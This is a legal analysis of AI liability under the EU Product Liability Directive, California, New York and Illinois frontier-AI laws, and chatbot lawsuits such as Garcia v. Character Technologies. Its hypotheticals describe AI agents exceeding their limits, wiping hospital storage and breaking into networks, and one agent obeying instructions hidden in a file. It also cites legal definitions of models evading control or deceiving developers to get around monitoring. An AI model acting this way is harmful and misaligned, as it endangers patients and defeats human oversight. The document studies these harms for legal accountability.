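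Many frontier developers are based outside the EU. The victim can sue such a developer directly, and can also sue the product's importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the product can be liable. Distributors and some online marketplaces are liable if they cannot name a responsible company in the EU within a month. These rules suit physical goods, but if a Californian developer sells access to its model directly to European customers, there may be no importer or shipper to sue.

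The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Uploading code to a public repository does not by itself count as commercial, but asking for money or personal data usually does, unless the data is for improving the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers for its other services. It probably does not, because the directive covers products that businesses supply free of charge. Januschewsky, a software developer in Austria, reads the rule this way for a free tool on a company's website, though he isn't sure. If a business builds an exempt model into something it sells, the business, not the model's author, is liable for the model's defects.

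### When a deployer builds on someone else's model

Suppose that in 2027 a Dutch company starts selling, under its own name, an AI agent that maintains hospital computers. The agent depends on a Californian developer's model, which it accesses over the internet. In 2028, twelve hospitals tell the agent to install security updates, and it shuts down patient monitoring and wipes the hospitals' storage. Patients die, records disappear, and pharmacies and suppliers that rely on the hospitals' systems stop trading for two weeks.

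The Dutch company is the agent's manufacturer, and would be even if another firm had written all the code, because its name is on the product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) warned businesses that a firm selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for lost money.

The developer's position is less obvious, because the directive does not apply to services as such, and access to a model looks much like a service. But software counts as a product even when the customer uses it through the cloud. A digital service also counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to its use. This agent could do nothing without the model. The developer might still argue that its model is not covered, because the preamble mentions providers of AI "systems", which the AI Act distinguishes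 from the models inside them. That defence seems weak, since the preamble gives AI systems only as one example of software.

The model is therefore probably a component, and its developer is liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The Dutch company is also liable for the model's defects because it chose to build the model into its agent. Victims can claim the full amount from either company. The companies can agree on how to divide the compensation between them, but no contract can reduce what they owe the victims.

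The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or from instructions the Dutch company gave the developer. Its argument would be good if the company had let the agent delete anything on any server without asking a human, but poor if the company had forbidden deletions and the model made them anyway.

If the hospitals had built the agent for their own use, they would be its manufacturer. A hospital that only uses someone else's agent is not its manufacturer, but it may be liable under other rules.

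A company that alters a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer if the change is substantial. Where product safety rules don't define a substantial change, it is one that alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment had not foreseen, and that also creates or increases a hazard. Fine-tuning an AI model can meet this test even if it takes little computing power. SB 1047 drew the line by computing power, so a third party could have used a small amount to remove a model's safeguards without becoming its developer. Under the directive, however, a developer that offers fine-tuning as a service consents to the changes, so the altered model stays within its control.

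### Proving a claim

The daughter of a patient who died in one of the hospitals sues both companies. She must prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. As under the consumer-expectations test that some American courts use, the daughter need not show that a safer alternative design existed. The court considers all the circumstances, including:

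- the product's design, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use;
- its effects in combination with other products;
- any ability to keep learning after release;
- safety and cybersecurity requirements, and any recall;
- the needs of its intended users.

A warning cannot make a dangerous product safe, so the companies gain little by stating in the manual that the agent may behave unpredictably. The daughter, for her part, cannot prove a defect just by pointing to a better version released later.

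The directive's preamble comes close to the wording that Bengio and colleagues added in 2024. Under it, a company that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should be liable for the resulting harm. The preamble guides courts but, unlike the directive's articles, does not bind them. Even so, this sentence would make it hard to argue that an agent was safe because nobody could have predicted its mistake.

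#### Evidence and presumptions

Once the daughter has shown in court that her claim is plausible, the companies must disclose relevant evidence. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protects trade secrets. It can also order a company to present technical records in a form she can understand, which may mean preparing new documents. This disclosure duty is a large change in some countries. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond the country's existing rules, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

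The daughter can also rely on several presumptions, each of which the companies may rebut.

| What the victim shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | Defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use | Defect |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
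| Proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The third row, which covers obvious malfunctions, may be enough for her. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and an agent that wipes a hospital's storage while installing updates is fairly similar.

The second row is less useful for now because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which would be natural safety rules to cite. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports new dates of December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. The daughter cannot claim a breach of these duties until they apply, and even then she would have to show that the agent was a high-risk system.

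The rule in the last row was written with AI in mind. The daughter would not have to explain how the model works, or why its workings make her case hard to prove. She would only have to show that a defect was likely, whereas national law might otherwise require a high degree of probability.

After a disaster with many victims, claimants may be unable to prove even that causation was "likely". Suppose 30 intensive-care patients died that week, when 20 would normally have died. The agent caused ten deaths, but if nobody can tell which ten, the chance that it caused any particular death is only one in three. All 30 families might therefore sue and lose. Medical records could help show which deaths the agent caused, but here the agent destroyed them.

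#### Attacks and misuse

The manufacturer of a defective product owes the same compensation even if a third person also contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of an attacker who exploits a security weakness. If a criminal had hidden instructions in a file and the agent had followed them, the daughter could still recover everything from the two companies, as long as this weakness made the agent less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

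Victims would find it harder to hold a developer liable when a user deliberately asks its model for help with a crime. Courts judge safety by reasonably foreseeable use, which includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The preamble's examples are inattentive machine operators and children, and someone making a virus is hardly comparable. The victims would have to persuade the court that the public is entitled to expect a model to refuse such requests. That is a reasonable expectation of a chat assistant in 2026, but the directive doesn't settle the point, and the developer would also argue that the harm came from information. The directive therefore suits accidents with AI agents much better than epidemics that criminals start with a model's help.

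### Which losses the directive covers

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They don't have to have bought the product, so a patient or a passer-by has the same rights as a customer. The losses in the hospital case divide as follows.

| Loss | Recoverable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' deaths and injuries | Yes | Includes medical and funeral costs and lost income |
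| A survivor's trauma | Yes, if doctors recognise it as an illness | Counts as personal injury |
| Pain and suffering | Depends on the country | National law decides |
| Treatment that a health insurer paid for | Yes, if the patient's claim passed to the insurer | The insurer takes over the patient's right |
| A patient's ruined home monitor | Yes | Private property |
| Private files the agent erased | Yes, unless a free backup exists | Data with no professional use |
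| The hospitals' ruined equipment | No | Purely professional property |
| The hospitals' records | No | Professional data |
| Pharmacies' and suppliers' lost sales | No | Purely economic loss |
| Wages of staff the pharmacies sent home | No | Purely economic loss |

The rules for property and data differ slightly. If a self-employed physiotherapist uses one laptop for work and family life, she can claim for the laptop but not for patient files on it. Nobody can claim for the lost hospital records, but a patient who receives the wrong drug because a record is missing can claim for the injury.

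If the deaths and injuries came to €60 million, the hospitals' own losses to €340 million and other businesses' losses to €1.6 billion, the directive would cover €60 million of the €2 billion total, or 3 per cent. Companies that considered only this liability would have little reason to pay for precautions that mainly kept businesses running. The hospitals could still sue under their contracts or national fault law, and other businesses might have a claim where national law compensates purely economic loss, but neither could rely on the directive's presumptions.

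This gap is one reason to want further legislation. In October 2026 lawmakers in Parliament were split over bringing back separate AI liability rules, as Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The existing directive easily covers an exploding charger, so the hospitals' wiped servers are a better argument for a new law.

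The directive is generous to victims for the losses it covers. It lets them recover the first €500 of property damage, which the old rules excluded, and its preamble says member states should not cap a manufacturer's liability. But it does not require companies to carry insurance. If the liable companies are insolvent, a member state can choose to compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably one without public money.

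### Defences

#### Could anyone have discovered the defect?

The most important defence for AI developers is the development risk defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, because the court considers the most advanced knowledge that was accessible anywhere. A company therefore gains nothing by declining to investigate its own model, whereas it might under negligence law. The developer might still benefit from its rivals' secrecy, since another laboratory's unpublished results are arguably not accessible.

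The defence also depends on when the defect became discoverable. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, researchers publish a test in June that would reveal its defect, and the accident happens in September. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer still controlled it in June, and the defence probably fails. The developer could argue from the wording of the article that only January counts, but the preamble refers to the whole period of control. If people downloaded the model in January and the developer could not update their copies, its control may have ended then, and the defence could succeed. This gives developers a reason to publish weights, as does the difficulty of tracing harm to downloaded models, even though they can no longer correct a dangerous model once its weights are published.

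It is harder to decide what the developer had to be able to discover. The developer will say that nobody could have found the particular chain of decisions that led the agent to wipe the storage. The daughter will say that the defect was giving an unpredictable system the power to delete records, and that everyone in the field knew such systems were unpredictable. In 2019 the Commission's expert group wanted to withhold the defence in this situation. The EU kept the defence without that exception, which helps the developer, but the preamble's sentence on unexpected behaviour helps the daughter. She seems to have the better case if a known precaution, such as asking a human before deleting anything, would have prevented the harm.

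Member states can remove this defence. They may keep existing laws that do so if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new law removing it must be limited to specific categories of product, serve the public interest and be proportionate, and the state must wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A country could presumably remove the defence for frontier models. Finland will continue to exclude the defence, Reed Smith reports, whereas Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Patients harmed by an AI agent because of a defect that nobody could have discovered could therefore recover damages in Finland but not in Germany.

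#### Models that never reached the market

A developer is also not liable if it proves that it neither placed the model on the EU market nor put it into service, meaning its first commercial use in the EU. Under the preamble, a manufacturer should not be liable if someone else took the product without its consent, which would cover stolen weights. A worm that escapes during a test in California would also fall outside the directive, even if it killed patients in Europe. Jahangir notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate about harm during testing.

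Other defences are narrower. For example, a developer is not liable if obeying the law caused the defect, but merely complying with safety rules is not enough. Victims generally have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

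### Which products, and in which countries?

The new rules cover products that first reach the EU market, or first go into commercial use there, after 8 December 2026. The original text applied to products launched after 9 December, and the 1985 rules to those launched before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

Which rules apply depends on when a product was released, not on when it causes harm. If a developer launched a model in November 2026 and it injures someone in 2028, the old rules apply, and it is unclear whether they cover software. A substantial modification, through an update or the system's own continued learning, makes the model a new product under the new rules, but a minor security fix would not. The directive does not specify how to date access to a model hosted on the developer's servers, so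 courts may have to decide whether a customer who signs up in 2027 receives a 2026 product. The question will matter less for hosted models because developers often replace their leading ones, but copies of older open-weight models could remain in use for years.

The state of national law was uneven less than four months before the deadline, when Reed Smith surveyed all 27 members.

| Progress | Member states |
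|---|---|
| Completed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October 2026, and the government published it on 27 October. Sweden was heading for a short delay, as a parliamentary committee had in November backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Austria was further behind. Its justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. Northern Ireland is outside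 the EU but must also implement the directive by the deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

Delay hurts victims because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies. In a country that has missed the deadline, an injured person must sue under the old national law and ask the court to interpret it as closely to the directive as its wording allows. Januschewsky advises software makers not to rely on the delay, since Austria has little freedom to change the rules.

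Member states may depart from the directive only where it allows them to, but some draft national laws may go further. Finland and Sweden propose wording that would make it easier for victims to use the presumption that applies when a case is excessively difficult to prove. This would help people injured by opaque AI systems, but Reed Smith notes that the directive does not expressly permit states to vary this threshold, so courts may have to decide whether the national versions are valid.

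## State laws after the veto, 2025–2026

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills on frontier AI. This bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but doesn't make them pay for harm their models cause. New York rewrote a law of its own along the same lines in March 2026, and Illinois followed that July. In all three states, victims of a catastrophe would still have to rely on older law for compensation.

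### Why the states chose disclosure

After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says the report strongly emphasized transparency and suggests that this encouraged Wiener to add safety rules to SB 53 the following month. Disclosure was also easier for companies to accept because the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The legislature presented SB 53 as a way to make that practice compulsory and consistent.

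SB 53 reduced SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care to an unenforceable statement in its opening findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Wiener's July draft required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passage, as the version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows.

Newsom had objected that SB 1047 ignored dangerous small models. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it also leaves out many small models. The legislature conceded that smaller companies' models might eventually pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Newsom's decisions to veto SB 1047 and sign SB 53 are easier to reconcile if he cared more about how burdensome the rules were than about which models they covered.

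In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. She complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original bill would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, IAPP reported. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 adopted most of California's definitions and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

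Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to the Daily Herald.

### What the laws require

A frontier developer, under all three laws, is one that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

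- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition is narrower than SB 1047's definition of critical harm. If criminals had used a model to attack a water company and caused $600 million of damage, the vetoed bill could have applied. Under SB 53, that damage is too small. Even at $2 billion, the attack would probably not count if humans directed it, because the law covers help to human attackers only when they are making or releasing the kinds of weapons it lists.

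A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what results would cause it to act, how it secures its models against theft, and how it manages risks from using them internally. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of any outside testers. It must also send the state summaries of its risk assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

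The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and fines.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
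| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can seek the fine | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Can victims sue under the law? | No | No | No |

The law firm Latham & Watkins calls the Illinois audits the first that any American law has required of large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and bars the auditor from having a financial stake in the developer. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and how good its internal controls are, but the act doesn't require anyone to certify that the framework itself is adequate.

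New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must register with this office, name their main owners and pay its costs. The office can tighten the law by writing further rules, including additional reporting requirements, without another vote by the legislature.

The maximum fine under California's SB 53, $1 million, is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. The lowest cap on a first fine under SB 1047 was about ten times as high. But SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek a fine before anyone has been hurt, whereas the final SB 1047 required actual harm or an imminent threat. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under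 it.

Only employees can bring a private claim under SB 53. An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can sue if the company punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

### How disclosure can help a victim in court

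Suppose a developer promises in its published framework to test whether a new AI agent can break into computer networks, and to restrict the agent's internet access if it can. The agent proves able to do so, but managers release it without the restriction to meet a deadline. In 2027 the agent enters a Californian hospital's network on its own and disables equipment, and several patients die. Their families cannot sue under SB 53, but they can sue for negligence and use as evidence the framework that SB 53 required the developer to publish.

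As Ramakrishnan noted, a safety policy that a company ignored already helps a plaintiff show that the harm was foreseeable and that the company failed to take reasonable care. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a policy and a summary of their test results. Plaintiffs can also compare a developer's policy with those of its large rivals.

Under California's SB 53, a developer that ignores its published framework breaks the law as well as a promise. California courts presume negligence if a defendant violated a statute and caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. If victims' families sued, the developer would argue that SB 53 is meant to inform the public, citing the legislature's stated intent "to create more transparency". The families would cite the rest of the same sentence, which concerns due care in proportion to foreseeable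 risks. The developer's reading seems closer to the text, but even without the presumption, a jury could treat the broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

A developer may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but it must keep the full information for five years, and the families' lawyers can demand it once the case is under way. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so the families could not request them from the state, but the exemption does not expressly protect the developer's own copies from a court order. An earlier report about a similar agent would be strong evidence that the company knew of the problem.

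There may be few such reports, because the laws define critical safety incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it leads to death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that openly broke into a company and destroyed $20 million of data would usually not count. Many of the near misses that Weil wanted courts to learn from would therefore go unreported.

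Developers can also protect themselves by promising little in their frameworks. California requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject, and a vague description gives a plaintiff little to use. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which should leave less room for vague answers.

Following a detailed framework would help a developer defend itself but would not give it a safe harbour, because both laws preserve other duties and remedies. New York's law also expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that another person, entity or "factor" was responsible. This preserves existing defences without creating a new one.

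SB 53 and the RAISE Act also partly meet the scientists' request for liability when safety claims prove false. Both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would therefore owe nothing for calling a model safe if its careful tests had missed a danger, while one that lied could face a $1 million fine, paid to the state and not to the victims.

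### AB 316 and SB 243

Another California law of October 2025, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's AB 316, directly affects lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, these defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026. It has no minimum model size or severity of harm, so it would apply to catastrophes as well as to lesser harms, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice.

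In the hospital case, the developer could not defend itself by asking the jury to blame the agent. A hospital contractor that had adapted the agent, or a business that had used it, could not do so either. This prevents the companies in the chain from all blaming an agent that nobody can sue.

AB 316 creates no new liability, and the families must still prove negligence or a defect. O'Melveny, a law firm, overstates the effect of AB 316 when it writes that the law ensures defendants are held legally responsible for harm from the AI they develop, modify or use. Baker Botts, another law firm, more accurately calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The defence that AB 316 bars was probably weak anyway, since the law in general does not treat an AI system as a person who can take the blame.

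AB 316 expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation and foreseeability. A developer may not argue that the agent acted on its own, but may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. A judge may find it hard to separate the two arguments, because an agent's independence is often the reason its behaviour was difficult to predict. AB 316 leaves negligence law on this question unchanged. The wording the scientists added to their request in 2024 would have gone further, because it treats harm from deploying a powerful and unpredictable system as foreseeable.

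*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, addresses that danger in companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might be misled, and must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. They must also regularly remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

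A person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an order to stop it, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum makes a suit worthwhile even if the loss is small or hard to measure. Newsom signed this private right of action for chatbot users within two weeks of signing a frontier law that gives victims of a catastrophe no such right. SB 243 will rarely matter in a catastrophe, since it covers one kind of product and its duties mostly protect that product's users.

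### Bills that would have expanded liability

A 2025 bill in Rhode Island, S 358, came closest to the strict liability that Weil had proposed. It would have made a developer liable when its model injured someone other than a user through conduct that would be a tort or a crime if a human did it. This applied only if the user had neither intended nor reasonably foreseen that conduct. An employer is similarly liable for a delivery driver's careless crash, even if it trained and supervised the driver well.

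Under the Rhode Island bill, the families in the hospital case would only have had to show that a human who did what the agent did would have been at fault, even if the developer could not have foreseen the agent's behaviour. The bill would have been much less useful against deliberate misuse, because a criminal who asks a model for help with a virus intends the harm. The legislature did not pass the bill in 2025.

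Illinois's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (SB 3590), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced on 5 February 2026, would have let people sue developers over defective design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. A deployer would have been liable as a developer if it substantially changed the product, or if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing the product contrary to the warranty. The bill would have settled whether Illinois product liability law applies to AI. SB 315, which Illinois passed that summer, followed the disclosure model instead.

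### Bills that would have limited it

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California in 2025. As first proposed, the bill would have had the Attorney General license private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have helped shield developers from lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. Strict certifiers could have made developers take precautions before an accident, which a lawsuit cannot do directly. But developers would have been the certifiers' customers, and lenient certifiers could have attracted more of them. The legislature did not pass the bill in 2025.

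Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, filed by Senator Bill Cunningham on 4 February 2026, would have required much less of developers in return for protection from liability. A developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

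Suppose a developer's protocol includes only a weak test for chemical weapons. The developer runs the test, publishes the results and releases the model, which then helps someone make a nerve agent that kills 120 people. The victims' families prove that any careful company would have run a better test. They would have a strong case under ordinary negligence law but would lose under SB 3444, because the developer was careless rather than reckless and did what its own protocol required.

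The threshold makes the result stranger, because a developer's liability would end just where the harm became catastrophic. If courts awarded $5 million per death and nobody else was seriously hurt, a careless developer could owe $495 million for 99 deaths and nothing for 100. The shield would also weaken deterrence, since the largest developers could pay $1 billion or $2 billion, and the threat of having to do so gives them a reason to take care. It may weaken deterrence little for a $1 trillion loss, which a developer couldn't pay anyway.

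The bill also would not have secured much new disclosure in exchange for immunity. A developer could have skipped the protocol and the report if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. It could also have qualified for immunity by complying with another state's substantially similar rules. California's SB 53 already required large developers to publish frameworks and reports, so Illinois might have given them immunity for complying with that law.

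OpenAI supported SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic representative called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That description overlooks the exception for recklessness but is otherwise fair. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reported that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cited a poll in which 90 per cent of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question, as he described it, did not mention the exemption's conditions, so the figure probably overstates opposition to this bill.

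The bill never left committee. The Senate extended its deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then took the same side on SB 315, which did not change existing liability.

### Florida's proposal on chatbots and crime

In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed making AI companies liable for crimes in which their chatbots have a role. He had already accused OpenAI of facilitating a deadly shooting at Florida State University. His plan includes heavy fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring of companies, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

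Florida's approach is almost the reverse of Illinois's SB 3444, under which a developer whose chatbot helped someone make a nerve agent could have escaped liability. In Florida, the same developer might face punishment. The payments to victims would also provide compensation, which the fines under the disclosure laws do not.

The effect of Uthmeier's plan would depend largely on what prosecutors had to prove about the company. Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, and a chatbot's answer does not show that anyone at the developer knew of the crime or wanted to help with it. Few cases would succeed if the state had to prove such knowledge. Without that requirement, a developer could be punished for an answer its model gave despite reasonable safeguards, and it might respond by making the model refuse many harmless questions. The plan was still at an early stage that September,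 and Uthmeier needed Florida's legislature to pass it.

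## Lawsuits over chatbots, 2024–2026

Most of the new state laws leave victims to rely on older tort law, which American courts have begun to apply to chatbots. The plaintiffs are mainly people who blame a chatbot for their delusions, and relatives of people who died by suicide or were killed by a chatbot user. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss one of these suits, and the parties later settled it. Many others were pending in late 2026, nearly all against OpenAI. No jury is known to have reached a verdict in any of these suits.

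### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people chat with invented characters, and its listing described it as suitable for children 12 and over. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a few months. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, sometimes sexually, and wrote in a journal that he had fallen in love with one of them. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media.

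His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and told the character that he could come home to her right away. The character replied, "please do my sweet king", and moments later he killed himself. Garcia sued that autumn. She told a Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a suicide (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025).

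She sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her main claims were defective design, failure to warn and negligence. She alleged that the design was defective partly because the app had no age check and no way to report problems or block indecent content. She also objected that the characters imitated human mannerisms and often insisted they were real people. She said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the dangers.

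The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. On 21 May 2025 she let nearly all the claims proceed, rejecting only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

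#### Product status

Florida follows section 402A, the 1965 rule on defective products, which does not define "product". Courts generally refuse to apply the rule to ideas and words. A mother could not sue the maker of a violent video game for a defective product after a player stabbed her son, because the alleged harm came from what the game expressed. But in 2022 a Florida trial court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product after a driver hit someone. The plaintiff claimed that the app's design distracted drivers.

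Conway drew the same distinction within Character.AI, holding that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the missing age check, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She reasoned that even if conversations had harmed Sewell, the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point about the human mannerisms, which consist largely of words the chatbot writes. His objection is weaker for an age check, which a developer could add without changing anything a character says. Goldman also doubted that a court could constitutionally require one. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That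 ruling weakens his second objection, at least for sexual content.

#### Free speech

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway let the company assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of men under 21.

But Conway was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". She reasoned that speech has to express something, and that the defendants had not explained why words produced by a language model do. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a human being really makes the expressive choice when a social network tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts. Barrett's remarks were not binding, and Conway left room to reconsider later in the case.

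Goldman replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the question is who is speaking. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that Conway was wrong, and the free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), the digital-rights organisations CDT and EFF urged her to allow an immediate appeal.

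The critics are probably right that a higher court would treat at least some chatbot output as speech. That would not necessarily end a case like Garcia's. A court would still have to decide whether the First Amendment protects a company from liability for leaving out an age check, or for letting a character pose as a licensed therapist.

#### Duty

People generally have no legal duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had custody of her son. Conway instead applied a general rule of Florida law that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk of harming others, and can control that risk, must take precautions. She held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app to the public.

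The rule is based on a broad "zone of risk", so Garcia did not have to show that anyone could have foreseen what happened to Sewell in particular. This is close to the approach Abungu recommends for AI agents. Courts in states with a narrower test of duty might have dismissed the negligence claim.

#### Google's part

Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two men left and founded Character Technologies. Google later supplied the start-up with computing power, and in August 2024 it rehired both men as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

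Conway allowed two theories against Google. One treats Google as a component maker, which is liable if its component is defective and causes the harm. It is also liable if it helped substantially to build the component into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. The app's use of technology that Google had published would not have been enough. But Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's specialised chips.

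The other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. Conway found it plausible that Google had this knowledge because its employees had researched the dangers of LaMDA. She reasoned that Google had tailored its help to one customer, unlike Twitter, which the Supreme Court refused in 2023 to hold liable for terrorists' use of its ordinary service.

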